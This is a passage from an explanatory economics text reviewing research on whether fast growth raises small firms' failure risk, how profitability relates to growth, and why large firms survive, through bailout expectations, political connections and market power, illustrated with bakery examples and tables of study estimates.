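Taymaz and colleagues looked at other precautions such owners might take. An owner can borrow, lease equipment instead of buying it, and pay staff partly in bonuses, which lowers the cost of dismissing them under Turkish law. If the business fails, lenders, leasing companies and workers bear part of the loss. In Turkish manufacturing, firms that did more of this were less likely to survive. Taymaz and colleagues interpret this as owners preparing for a risk they could already see, although debt can also cause failure.

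Starting small can be a precaution of the same kind. A woman who doubts that the neighbourhood will buy her bread may rent only one small shop. If it closes a year later, its size and its closure have the same cause, and opening three shops would only have increased her losses.

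## Does fast growth raise or lower the risk of failure?

Early research suggested that growth lowers a firm's risk of failure, although growing could itself be dangerous even if large firms may be safer than small ones. Bruce Phillips and Bruce Kirchhoff (1989) found that 39.8% of small new American firms were still open after six years. The survival rate was 65.0% among firms that added at least one employee and 77.5% among the fastest growers.

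A gap like this can appear even if hiring does nothing for survival, because a firm that closes early has less time to hire anyone. Suppose every new firm has a 14.2% chance of closing each year, which leaves 40% open after six years. Suppose also that each firm without employees has a 20% chance each year of hiring its first. Of the firms that hire someone in that time, 52% are still open at the end, compared with 24% of those that don't. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to measure growth in one period and closure in a later one.

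### British start-ups

Coad and colleagues sorted the Barclays start-ups into ten equal groups by how much their sales grew between the first and second years, then counted how many in each group survived the third year. About 77% of all the firms survived, but only 47% of those in the bottom group, whose sales had fallen by more than 60%. Survival was highest in the seventh or eighth group from the bottom. The two fastest-growing groups did better than average but worse than the groups just below them.

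Moderate growth was still quite fast by the standards of older firms. A quarter of the start-ups increased their sales by more than 43% in the second year, and a tenth more than doubled them. Coad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with growth in the fifth year, during the recession.

The differences between the top groups were small enough to be due to chance, so Coad and colleagues pooled all the years and compared firms with similar sales, owners, industries and banking records. Firms that grew faster were more likely to survive the next year, except among the fastest-growing quarter, where they were less likely to survive.

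The estimates imply that if a firm with steady sales has an 80% chance of surviving the next year, a similar firm whose sales halved has a 72% chance. The drop is smaller for firms whose sales tripled. Among the fastest-growing quarter of firms, if a firm whose sales rose by half has an 80% chance, a similar firm whose sales tripled has a 76% chance.

The results for default on bank debts are more worrying. About 3.5% of the yearly records ended in default. If a firm whose sales rose by half has that risk, a similar firm whose sales tripled has a risk of about 8%. Part of this increase may come from fast-growing firms borrowing more, since a firm with no debts can't default. But the fast growers that closed tended to have erratic income and unauthorized overdrafts, and none of the firms had listed on a stock exchange, so these closures do not seem to be cases of owners selling successful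 firms.

When Coad and colleagues measured growth over three years instead of one, the added risk of failure from fast growth was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that short bursts of growth are harmful but longer expansions are not, and they advise governments to judge high-growth firms by their three-year records. But they also point out that only firms that survive for three years have a three-year growth rate, so a firm that triples its sales and closes the next year is left out. If this explains the result, fast growth is as dangerous as the one-year figures suggest.

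### Where the risk starts to rise

Researchers in other countries have also found that the risk of closing falls with growth and then rises, but they disagree about the growth rate at which it starts to rise. Zhou and van der Zwan used about 5.8 million yearly firm records from the Dutch business register for 1999–2012, leaving out firms that had merged, bought another business or restructured. Firms that grew by up to about 30% were the least likely to close. About 94% of the records came from firms with fewer than ten employees, so one or two hires could count as fast growth.

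Their main estimates compare firms that were the same size at the end of the growth period. If *g* is the change in the logarithm of employment over three years, the estimate is

ln(odds of closing) = −0.174*g* + 0.277*g*² − 0.255 ln(final size) + other factors

where the odds are the chance of closing divided by the chance of staying open. For a given final size, the risk is lowest when *g* is 0.174 / (2 × 0.277), or 0.31. But a firm that grows also becomes larger, and the last term shows that larger firms are safer. Since ln(final size) equals ln(starting size) + *g*, we can rewrite the equation as

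ln(odds of closing) = −0.429*g* + 0.277*g*² − 0.255 ln(starting size) + other factors

For a given starting size, the risk is lowest when *g* is 0.77. The two equations fit the data equally well but make different comparisons. Fixing the final size compares a bakery that grew to ten employees with one that has always had ten. Fixing the starting size compares two bakeries with five employees, one that stays at five and one that grows to ten. An owner deciding whether to expand needs the second comparison.

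Zhou and van der Zwan measured growth in four ways and estimated the curve for both kinds of comparison. The table gives the growth rate at which the risk is lowest, with logarithms converted to approximate percentages.

| Measure of growth | Firms with the same final size | Firms with the same starting size |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, average yearly percentage | 37% a year | 59% a year |
| Three years, logarithms | 11% a year | 29% a year |
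| One year, percentage | 63% | 92% |
| One year, logarithms | 36% | 179% |

The turning point depends too much on the method for any of these figures to serve as a limit on safe growth. One reason is that a curve with only *g* and *g*² is symmetric about its lowest point, so the shrinking firms help to determine where the risk starts to rise for the growing ones. Zhou and van der Zwan also sorted firms into growth bands, which does not force the results into this shape, and still found a higher risk in many of the fastest bands. But this comparison again held final size constant. The rise in risk was clearest among firms with fewer than ten employees, and sometimes absent among those with 10 to 249.

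In an earlier Dutch study, *The risk of growing fast*, de Kok, Zhou and Hartog (2012) found that survival peaks only at very high growth rates, and concluded that faster growth goes with better survival for the large majority of firms. Aviad Pe'er, Ilan Vertinsky and Thomas Keil (2016) found a curved relationship between growth and survival in Canadian data and were more concerned about the dangers of rapid growth.

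Choi and colleagues studied establishments in Georgia and called them "high-growth" if their staff grew by more than 72.8% in three years or, for those with fewer than ten employees, if they added at least eight. About 78% of high-growth establishments lasted ten years, compared with 55% of the others that had survived at least three. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about 30% of the high-growth group grew that fast in their first three years, and the rest had to survive longer to qualify.

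Choi and colleagues' yearly estimates are more reliable because they relate closure to growth over the previous three years. The risk of closure fell as growth rose, until an establishment had grown by about 400% in three years, or 71% a year. Above that rate, the risk rose. Few establishments grew that fast, and most of those had fewer than 20 employees. When Choi and colleagues left them out, the risk no longer rose.

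Coad and Kato found that sales growth among young Japanese companies generally went with a lower risk of merger, voluntary liquidation and bankruptcy, but they report that rapid growth raised the risk of exit. They estimate that the overall risk of exit starts to rise only when a company's sales grow to about 3.7 times their previous level in one year, and the risk of bankruptcy when sales roughly triple.

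Coad and Kato also tried each company's average growth since it was founded. On this measure, the risk of bankruptcy starts to rise at about 44% a year, which casts doubt on the idea that only short bursts of growth are dangerous. However, the measure mixes companies that had grown for two years with companies that had grown for six. In their data, growth was also a poor predictor of whether a particular company would go bankrupt. Among companies with two years of above-median growth, 0.8% went bankrupt, compared with 1.1% of those with two years below the median.

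### Studies that found growth harmful on average

Frédéric Delmar, Alexander McKelvie and Karl Wennberg (2013) and Pernille Gjerløv-Juel and Christina Guenther (2012) found that growth was associated with lower survival on average, not just at extreme rates. Coad and colleagues criticize both studies for using bad controls.

Gjerløv-Juel and Guenther studied early growth and held both starting and final size constant. Suppose two bakeries each opened with five employees and have 20 today. The first had 30 employees in its third year and has shrunk since, while the second had ten and has doubled. The first is probably more likely to close, but because of its recent decline, not its early growth. The choice of which size to hold constant can matter even without such a reversal. In the Dutch figures, comparing firms of the same final size instead of the same starting size cut the coefficient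 on growth from −0.429 to −0.174, which hides more than half of the benefit.

Delmar and colleagues held return on assets constant. Whether they should have depends on when the firm earned the profits. If growth raises a firm's profits and those profits keep it open, holding them constant hides a real benefit of growth. But profits earned before the growth might have caused both the growth and the survival, in which case ignoring them would give growth too much credit.

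### How growth could cause failure

The simplest danger of fast growth is running out of cash. Customers often take around 90 days to pay, while a firm has to pay its staff and suppliers much sooner. Suppose a bakery sells £100,000 of bread to supermarkets every quarter, immediately pays costs of 90p per £1 of sales, and receives its money a quarter later. With steady sales, it takes in £100,000 a quarter and pays out £90,000. If its orders double, it still takes in £100,000 from the previous quarter but has to pay out £180,000, so it needs to find £80,000 even though its profit has doubled.

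If sales grow by a fraction *g* in a quarter, the cash left over is

last quarter's sales × (1 − 0.9(1 + *g*))

This is positive as long as *g* is below about 11%, so the bakery can grow by about 52% a year without borrowing. If its costs were 95p for each £1 of sales, it could grow by only about 23% a year. The first bakery needs no outside money if its sales rise by 50% evenly over a year, but it is £35,000 short if they rise by 50% in one quarter. This would explain why short bursts of growth looked more dangerous than longer expansions among the British start-ups, and why unauthorized overdrafts were common among the fast growers that closed.

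Coad and colleagues note that growth also helps new businesses borrow, because rising sales give lenders evidence that the business works. But they cite research in which fast-growing firms paid higher interest rates on their loans.

A second danger comes from the Penrose effect. Managers who are busy training newcomers may neglect deliveries and costs, and rush other decisions. Some tasks also cost more when a firm hurries them. Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool pointed out in 1989 that a crash research programme, which spends at twice the rate for half as long, tends to be less effective than a steady one.

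A firm that grows fast may also hire badly. In a 2014 study, Coad and others found that high-growth firms took on more people who have trouble finding work, and they presume that these firms could not wait for better candidates. Those workers may have been good, though, and Michael Dahl and Steven Klepper argue that growing new firms attract more applicants and so can hire more productive people. Neither study shows that new hires caused a firm to close.

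These problems get worse if the growth doesn't last. If a bakery buys ovens and hires 20 people for a supermarket contract and the contract ends, it will sell the ovens at a loss and face costly dismissals. This must happen often, because fast growth seldom continues. Choi and colleagues tracked high-growth establishments for the eight years after their fast growth, and only about 16% kept growing without a setback, while 38% closed.

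### Risky owners

Fast growth could also be correlated with failure without causing it, if owners who take risks are more likely to experience both. Coad and colleagues give the example of a firm that relies too heavily on one customer.

Suppose 100 cautious bakeries each grow by 5%, and 5% of them close the next year. Another 100 bakeries each depend on one large customer. Half of these double in size, and 15% of those close the next year. The other half shrink to half their size, and 25% of those close. Plotted against growth, these closure rates form a curve like the ones in the British and Dutch data, yet doubling made the risky bakeries safer than they would otherwise have been. The fastest growers close more often than the slow growers only because every bakery that doubled was a risky one.

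Data on how many customers each firm had would help to separate the danger of growth itself from the effect of having a risky owner, but Coad and colleagues had no such data. They did adjust for how much each firm's bank balance fluctuated, which may pick up some of the difference.

### Large firms and banks

Large companies can raise cash more easily, which may be why Paul Dunne and Alan Hughes (1994) found no link between growth and survival among large British companies in the 1980s. Easier access to cash would also fit the smaller rise in risk among larger Dutch firms.

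Banks may be an exception, because a bank can nearly always grow by lending to people who are less likely to repay. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz studied American banks between 1973 and 2014, comparing the quarter whose lending had grown fastest over three years with the quarter whose lending had grown slowest. Over the next three years, the fast growers' shares performed worse, their return on assets fell, and they set aside more money for bad loans. The study measured performance, not closure, but it shows that three years of fast growth can harm a firm's later performance when the firm grows by accepting worse customers.

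### What growth causes

Growth appears to help survival largely because shrinking firms survive poorly, and shrinking is often a symptom of a coming closure. An owner who plans to retire next year may stop looking for customers now, so sales fall before the closure without causing it. Economists call this decline before exit the "shadow of death". Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson found that American manufacturing plants with falling employment were more likely to close than stable ones, but growing plants were no less likely to close than stable ones.

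Very fast growth can also be a symptom of financial trouble. A bakery that is short of cash might slash its prices to bring in money, and its sales would jump shortly before it closed. Coad and colleagues therefore recommend treating their results as associations rather than effects of growth. The same caution applies to the Dutch, Georgian and Japanese results, because the researchers observed firms whose owners had chosen how fast to grow.

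Even if the estimates are correct, fast growth reduces survival too little to stop fast growers from outgrowing slower-growing firms as a group. In the British example, the firm whose sales tripled had a 76% chance of surviving, compared with 80% for the firm whose sales rose by half. If the surviving firms kept their new customers, each £1 of initial sales would become about £2.30 for the fast growers and £1.20 for the slower ones, after accounting for closures. The fast growers would lose this advantage only if most of their extra sales disappeared.

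The evidence also suggests that the earlier example economy set the risk for growth-seeking firms too high. Those firms grew by 8% a year and had twice the hazard of other firms, but nearly all the turning points in these studies, where risk starts to rise with growth, are above 8% a year. The exceptions are estimates by Zhou and van der Zwan that leave out shrinking firms and compare firms of the same final size, one of which puts the turning point at about 6%. If both groups in the example had a hazard of 3%, growth-seekers would hold 91% of activity after 50 years instead of 69%.

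That calculation assumes growth is equally safe whatever the reason for it. One bakery company might grow by 8% a year because customers queue outside its shops. Another might grow just as fast because its manager keeps opening shops in towns that already have enough bakeries, and cuts prices to fill them. Sorting firms by growth rate would put both companies in the same group, and most firms in that group are probably more like the first. A growth-seeking organization is more like the second, and the closest evidence on that kind of growth is the record of the fast-lending banks.

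## Do profitable firms grow faster?

Profits could help tell those two bakery companies apart, since the one with queues outside should earn more than the one that cuts prices to fill its shops. The four views of firm growth also imply different links between profit and growth. If markets select for profit, profitable firms should take customers from the rest. If growth is mostly chance, a firm's profits should be a poor guide to its growth. If managers pursue growth for its own sake, some of the fastest-growing firms should earn less than they could. On the efficiency view, a firm that becomes more efficient should expand only until it reaches the size that suits its new costs.

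Most researchers measure profitability by the profit margin and efficiency by labour productivity. Suppose a bakery with ten employees sells £1 million of bread a year and spends £600,000 on flour, energy and other supplies. The remaining £400,000 is its value added, so its productivity is £40,000 per employee. If it pays £300,000 in wages, it has £100,000 left, a margin of 10% before interest, tax and wear on the ovens.

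### French and Italian manufacturers

In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Coad (2007) followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Firms with higher past profits later grew faster in employment and sales but more slowly in value added. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues conclude from these results that the link between profit and later growth is not robust.

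Their own study covers manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They plotted firms' growth in a single year against productivity, and then against profit margins, and found no clear slope in either plot. More productive firms had higher margins but did not use them to grow faster.

They then compared each firm with itself in other years. In nearly every industry, firms grew faster in years when their productivity and margins were higher than usual. The table shows how much of the variation in one measure the other explained, averaged across industries. The last two columns use four- or five-year averages.

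| Relationship | Italy, yearly | France, yearly | Italy, longer periods | France, longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and profit margin | 35% | 42% | 36% | 27% |
| Productivity and growth | 12% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Profit margin and growth | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

If profit margins explain 10% of the variance in growth, using them to forecast growth gives errors only about 5% smaller than assuming that every firm grows at the average rate. Bottazzi and colleagues give even lower estimates, with productivity typically explaining under 5% of the variance and profitability about 5%. But they seem to have discounted their figures twice, because their formula already measures a share of the total variance in growth.

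One reason for the weak link is that profitability persists from year to year much more than growth does. The coefficient for predicting a firm's margin from its margin the year before was close to 1, while the same coefficient for growth was below 0.2. If yearly growth consists of lasting differences between firms plus independent luck, the lasting differences can explain at most about a fifth of its variation. Even a perfect measure of a firm's lasting quality would therefore predict its growth in any one year poorly.

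But comparing each firm only with itself can hide an effect of profit on growth. If one bakery company is always more profitable than another and always grows faster, this method attributes the faster growth to an unrecorded difference between the two, even if higher profits caused it.

### High productivity or rising productivity?

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) dealt with this problem by including each firm's average productivity in its estimates. It covered 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the typical industry, productivity explained 19% of the variance in sales growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain. In all four countries, lasting differences between firms that were not recorded in the data explained more.

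Nearly all of productivity's contribution came from changes in productivity. In the typical industry, a firm with 1% higher productivity this year grew about 0.2 percentage points faster, but one with 1% higher productivity last year grew about 0.2 points more slowly. The two effects cancel out for a firm whose productivity stays the same. Suppose one bakery company produces £60,000 of value added per employee every year, while another improves from £30,000 to £33,000. The 10% improvement would add about two points to the second company's growth that year, but the first company's much higher productivity would add little to its growth.

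This finding counts against models like Nelson and Winter's, in which the most productive firms gain market share year after year. Dosi and colleagues say it contradicts most models of selection, including Jovanovic's. But in the version of Jovanovic's model set out earlier, a bakery's size follows its owner's estimate of its efficiency, so the bakery grows only when that estimate rises. A bakery that has been excellent for years has already expanded. The finding therefore fits the efficiency view better than the view that profitable firms keep expanding.

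Part of the measured effect of rising productivity on growth may come from how researchers calculate productivity. If the bakery with ten employees gets an order worth 10% of its sales and fills it without hiring anyone, its sales and productivity both rise by 10%, although it has not become better at baking. Dosi and colleagues accept that their estimates probably overstate the effect of productivity on growth.

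However, productivity levels could matter more over decades than these yearly figures suggest, because small, lasting differences in growth barely show up in yearly data. When Dosi and colleagues compared average growth over four years with average productivity in the same and the preceding years, productivity explained 10–15% of the variance in growth. That figure includes the effect of changes in productivity between the two periods.

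### How much do workers move to better firms?

If markets select strongly, industries should become more productive partly because more productive firms replace less productive ones. Economists test this by splitting an industry's productivity growth into the part due to changes within firms and the part due to shifts between them.

Suppose two bakery companies each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces £30,000 per employee and the other £50,000, so the average is £40,000. A year later, each produces £2,000 more per employee, and the more productive company employs 55% of the workers. The average is now £43,000. Of the £3,000 increase, £2,000 comes from improvements within the companies and £1,000 from workers moving to the more productive one.

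In the typical industry studied by Dosi and colleagues, shifts of workers between firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the contribution was −1%, so workers on balance moved slightly towards less productive firms. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. In the Italian data, the average contribution of shifts between firms was 41% when Bottazzi and colleagues measured market shares by employment, but −30% when they measured them by sales. Neither study could include firms that opened or closed, so both miss any selection through closures.

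Selection seems to be stronger among smaller firms, at least in Britain and the United States. Dosi and colleagues compared firms with fewer than 250 employees with larger ones. Shifts between firms made up a larger part of the smaller firms' contribution to productivity growth in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only about half of French and German industries. Managerial theories are mainly about large companies, where pressure from more productive rivals appears to be weaker.

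This pressure has also weakened over time in the United States. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues reported in 2020 that American firms' employment responded less to their productivity than it had in earlier decades, although the productivity gaps between firms had not narrowed. If so, inefficient firms can now keep their market share for longer.

### Low costs or loyal customers?

All these studies measure productivity in money, which mixes a firm's efficiency with how much its customers will pay. Suppose one bakery makes 30,000 loaves per employee and earns £2 on each after paying for ingredients, while another makes 40,000 and earns £1.50. Both have a productivity of £60,000 per employee, but the second is more efficient and the first has customers who will pay more for its bread.

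*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries where producers' prices and quantities could be observed separately. Producers that made more with the same resources tended to charge lower prices, so measuring their output in money hid part of their advantage. Earlier studies combined the effects of efficiency and customer demand, and so understated how much each affects survival. Markets select for profitability, which can come from low costs or from customers liking what a producer sells.

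The same problem may hide some of the link between efficiency and growth. A bakery that becomes more efficient and cuts its prices will attract customers and expand, but its value added per employee may hardly change.

### Does growth bring profit?

Growth might also lead to profit. In *Exploring the processes of firm growth*, Coad (2010) found that employment in French manufacturers tended to grow first, then sales, then profits. Growth in profits was generally not followed by much further growth in employment or sales. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if firms expanded by reinvesting their profits.

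*Disentangling the firm growth process* finds that, among French manufacturers from 1996 to 2004, hiring reduced profit growth directly, since new staff have to be paid, but also led to higher sales, which raised profits by more.

This doesn't show that the growth was good for the owners. The growth-seeking bakery company in the section on selection put £400,000 into shops that returned 4%, when 7% was available elsewhere. Its profits still rose by £16,000 a year, so the expansion would look like a success in a study of profit growth.

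Per Davidsson, Paul Steffens and Jason Fitzsimmons (2009) studied whether profit or growth should come first. They compared small firms that were profitable but growing slowly with firms that were growing fast on low profits. The profitable firms were more likely to reach high growth and high profits later, and the fast growers were more likely to end up with neither. Many readers would conclude that a founder should make a business profitable before expanding it.

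That may be good advice, but we would see the same pattern if profit had no effect on growth. Suppose each firm has a 90% chance of staying on the same side of the median for profit and a 50% chance of being above the median for growth, regardless of its past growth or profit. A profitable slow grower then has a 45% chance of being above the median for both in the next period, while an unprofitable fast grower has a 5% chance. Their chances of being below the median for both are 5% and 45%, respectively.

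Listed companies that expand quickly tend to be poor investments. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill found in 2008 that American companies whose total assets had grown fastest over a year had much lower stock returns the following year than companies whose assets had grown slowly or shrunk. Economists call this the asset-growth effect. One explanation is that investors expect too much from expansion and are disappointed, which fits Jensen's view that managers with spare cash spend it badly.

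Another explanation is that companies expand most when investors accept low returns. If investors require 6% a year instead of 10%, more new shops are worth opening, and later returns will be lower even if every shop is a good investment. The effect is also an unreliable measure of waste. If investors already know that a manager will waste money on expansion, they pay less for the shares, and their later returns can be normal.

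### Why don't profitable firms expand more?

Many profitable firms may not want to grow. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that markets leave firms a lot of freedom in how much they invest, export and diversify, so firms with very different efficiency can coexist. A baker who earns a good living from one shop may not want the trouble of running ten.

Access to finance also weakens the link between profit and growth. A company with high profits but no promising sites may pay the money to its owners.

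Some of the weakness may come from comparing firms that are not rivals. Both research teams give the example of Fiat and Ferrari, which are in the same industry but sell to different customers, so Ferrari's higher productivity would not take buyers away from Fiat. Dosi and colleagues suggest that this is why changes in productivity predict growth better than levels do, since an improvement helps a firm against its real rivals even if it is far behind other firms in its industry. They could be right, but the link was not strong in the French and Italian study either, which used narrower industries.

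These explanations have different implications for growth-seeking companies. If researchers are comparing the wrong firms, selection for profit may be stronger than it looks, and a company that wastes money on expansion will lose ground to its real rivals. If profitable firms are reluctant to expand, a growth-seeking company faces less competition for customers and can gain market share even if it earns a lower return on capital.

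Bottazzi and colleagues found that firms that grew faster did not have lower profits, which they think counts against managerial theories. But fast growers include both growth-seekers and firms with unusually good opportunities, and the second group's higher profits can hide the first group's lower ones. Suppose 100 companies grow by 3% a year and earn 14.1% on their capital, like the value-maximizing company in the Marris example. Another 100 grow by 6%. Eighty of these have better opportunities and earn 14.8%, while the other 20 are growth-seekers and earn 11.4%. The fast growers also earn 14.1% on average, so growth and profit appear unrelated even though a fifth of the fast growers are growing at their owners' expense. The same result could appear without any growth-seekers if the fast growers had been lucky, or if the most profitable firms chose not to expand.

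## Do large firms survive because of their size?

A company that keeps expanding past the point that suits its owners ends up large but not especially profitable. Whether it survives depends on why large firms close less often than small ones, and the studies of exit rates could not establish the reason.

If large firms survive only because their unit costs are lower, a company that grew without cutting its unit costs would be no safer. But size could also protect a bakery company with high costs if the government would rescue it, the mayor helps it get permits, or its customers have nowhere else to buy bread. Growth would make an inefficient organization safer only through advantages like these.

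### Too big to fail

Some firms are "too big to fail", meaning that lenders expect the government to rescue them because their collapse would do too much damage to everyone else. This expectation helps a firm even if it never needs rescuing, because it lowers the cost of borrowing. The yearly loss that a lender expects on each £100 is

£100 × chance of default × share lost without a rescue × (1 − chance of a rescue)

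Suppose two banks each have a 2% chance of defaulting in a year, and lenders would lose half their money if nobody stepped in. A small bank that nobody would rescue has to pay £1 a year in extra interest on each £100 it borrows. A large bank that lenders think has a 95% chance of being rescued pays only 5p. If both banks take more risk and their chance of default doubles, the small bank's extra interest rises by £1 and the large bank's by 5p, so the large bank has much less reason to be careful.

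In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) looked for this pattern in American bonds traded between 1990 and 2020. Until 2011, interest rates rose less with risk at the largest tenth of financial firms than at smaller ones. Size made no such difference among non-financial firms, so the ordinary benefits of size, such as having many sources of income, do not explain the result. In testimony to the US Senate, Anginer (2014) estimated that the subsidy averaged about $30 billion a year between 1990 and 2012 and exceeded $150 billion in 2009.

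After the 2008 crisis, governments made large banks hold more capital and gave regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's lenders while its branches stayed open. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used market prices to estimate how likely investors thought a rescue was for six of the largest American banks. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the implied chance of a rescue fell from about 95% before the crisis to between 80% and 90% afterwards. The average after the crisis was roughly 87%.

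That change raises borrowing costs a lot because lenders' expected losses depend on the chance of no rescue. If that chance rises from 5% to 13%, the large bank in the example pays 13p instead of 5p, an increase of 160%. Berndt and colleagues estimate that, for a given risk of insolvency, the real banks' costs of borrowing from large investors rose by roughly 170%. Large banks' extra interest rose by 0.34 percentage points after 2010, and Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, an unpublished paper that uses a different model, attributes 0.28 points of that rise to lower expectations of a rescue.

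Researchers disagree about how much of the subsidy is left. Acharya and colleagues found that large financial firms' advantage disappeared after 2012, which is hard to reconcile with an 87% chance of rescue. One possible reason is that banks had become safer, so interest rates had less variation in risk to reflect. The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, concluded in an evaluation that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind up. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a response to a draft of that evaluation, argued that "too-big-to-fail is still with us".

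Events in 2023 support the sceptics. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse that March, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS, with state guarantees, instead of using the new procedure for winding up a large bank. Holders of the bank's riskiest bonds lost everything, but its ordinary lenders did not.

### Who gets rescued, and what survives

Size does not guarantee a rescue. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Six months later Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with assets of $639 billion, could not find a buyer, and the government refused to provide public money. Lehman filed for what is still the largest bankruptcy in American history, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

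Acharya and colleagues found that interest rates fell more for large financial firms than for small ones after the Bear Stearns rescue, and rose more after Lehman failed. Lenders changed their expectations of a rescue each time. Acharya and colleagues add that American officials have long preferred to keep lenders guessing, a policy known as "constructive ambiguity".

A rescue can save a business without saving its managers' jobs, as happened at the American carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. General Motors had lost about $80 billion in four years, and its share of the American car market had halved since 1980. In December 2008, after Congress failed to agree on a rescue, President Bush gave both companies emergency loans. The Obama administration took them through bankruptcy in 2009, and the government's total support for the car industry was about $80 billion.

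General Motors kept making cars, but the government made its chief executive resign, its shareholders lost almost everything, and it closed brands such as Pontiac. Its bondholders also took heavy losses, so lenders had been right not to give large non-financial companies the discount they gave large banks. Chrysler passed into the control of the Italian carmaker Fiat. A manager who expanded a company in the hope of a rescue would probably lose his job if the rescue came, and the company would probably end up smaller.

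A growth-seeking bank may benefit more from the expectation of a rescue than from the rescue itself. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, which summarizes an earlier draft of Berndt and colleagues' paper, links the largest banks' rapid expansion before the crisis to their subsidized borrowing. It argues that the subsidy no longer has this effect.

### Political connections

Governments also rescue companies too small for their failure to threaten the economy. In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006) studied 450 listed companies in 35 countries whose top officers or large shareholders included a politician, or a politician's relative or friend. They matched each one with an unconnected company of similar value, usually in the same industry and country. Between 1997 and 2002, governments rescued 51 of the connected companies and 20 of the unconnected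 ones.

More than half of the rescued connected companies were in Malaysia and Thailand, which had just been through the Asian financial crisis. In the other countries, governments rescued 6.8% of connected companies and 3.9% of unconnected ones. Faccio and colleagues report that leaving out particular countries does not change their conclusion. They found that rescued companies with connections performed worse than those without, at the time of the rescue and over the next two years. So connections seem to have protected some of the weaker companies.

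The best evidence on everyday political connections comes from Italy, where local politicians issue permits and licences and often keep a job in a private firm while in office. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records on firms, their workers and local politicians from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one politician. Connected firms grew faster and were less likely to close, but their productivity did not grow faster.

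An earlier version, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), estimates the hazard for firms of the same size, industry and market share. We can convert these estimates into the increase in size that would have the same effect.

| Politicians the firm employs | Hazard compared with an unconnected firm | Extra size that would lower the hazard as much |
|---|---|---|
| Any local politician | 8% lower | About a quarter |
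| A member of the governing majority | 10% lower | About 30% |
| A mayor or other high-ranking politician | 24% lower | Almost double |

Connections therefore explain only a small part of why large firms last. In the same estimates, an unconnected firm with 500 employees has a hazard 85% lower than an unconnected firm with five. If the larger firm also employs a mayor, the gap widens to 89%.

Connected firms' employment grew about three percentage points a year faster than that of similar firms, while their labour productivity grew one to three points more slowly. But good firms might attract politicians, so Akcigit and colleagues also looked at elections won so narrowly that the result was close to random. Over the following year, firms that employed someone from the winning party grew about four points faster than firms that employed someone from the losing party, but their productivity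 growth did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that connections cause growth, but part of the gap arises because firms on the losing side did especially badly. The election evidence also concerns growth and productivity, while the hazard estimates compare firms that may differ in other ways.

A large firm can become politically connected without trying, because a firm with 1,000 employees is more likely than a firm with ten to have one who wins a council seat. The 2018 version reports that 45% of firms with more than 100 employees had a connection, and that in 63% of cases a firm first became connected through someone who already worked there. But chance alone would not explain another of Akcigit and colleagues' findings, that the leading firm in a market tended to employ more politicians per 100 office workers than its closest competitors and to apply for fewer patents.

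Connections may also protect large firms by keeping new ones out. Markets with more connected firms had fewer new entrants, and the firms that did enter were more likely to have connections themselves. *Connecting to power*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights, estimates that connections raise Italy's output by 1.2% by helping firms deal with bureaucracy, but reduce its long-run value by 3% by weakening innovation and competition.

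### Market power

A firm with few rivals can charge more, and a high margin helps it through bad years. Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for £1.50 and sells it for £2 in a town where its rivals' costs are £1.90. Another bakery has no rivals and charges £2.50 for a loaf that costs it £1.90 to make. Their margins are almost the same, 25% and 24%, and either could absorb a cost rise of more than 30% before making a loss.

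If the first bakery becomes careless and its costs rise to £1.90, its margin falls to 5%, and another 6% rise in costs would put it into loss. The second bakery already has those costs and still has a comfortable margin. Market power can therefore keep an inefficient firm open, while a firm whose margin comes from efficiency must stay efficient to keep it.

Economists disagree about which kind of margin has become more common. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, which they interpret as growing market power. A markup is the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. James Traina objected that they left out spending on marketing and management, and found a much smaller rise when he included it.

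David Autor and colleagues (2020) attribute rising concentration to efficiency, arguing that customers have moved to the most productive "superstar" firms. They found that sales concentration rose more in industries where productivity grew faster. Sharat Ganapati's work on American industries also points towards efficiency, because industries that became more concentrated tended to produce more and did not raise their prices faster than others. But both explanations can be true of the same firm, which may win its customers with low prices and then keep them because its rivals have closed.

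A firm can also use its profits to buy its competitors. Suppose a drug company earns £100 million a year from a medicine with no rivals, and a start-up is developing a similar one. If the start-up succeeds, each company will earn £30 million a year. The drug company would lose £70 million a year, more than twice what the start-up would gain, so it can offer a price the start-up's owners will gladly accept. Once it owns both medicines, selling the second might bring in only another £10 million a year. If finishing the research would cost more than the extra income is worth, the drug company will abandon the project.

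Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) called such deals "killer acquisitions". They followed thousands of drug projects and found that buyers were less likely to continue developing a project if it overlapped with a medicine they already sold, especially if that medicine had few competitors. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. A disproportionate number were just below the size at which buyers had to notify the American competition authorities.

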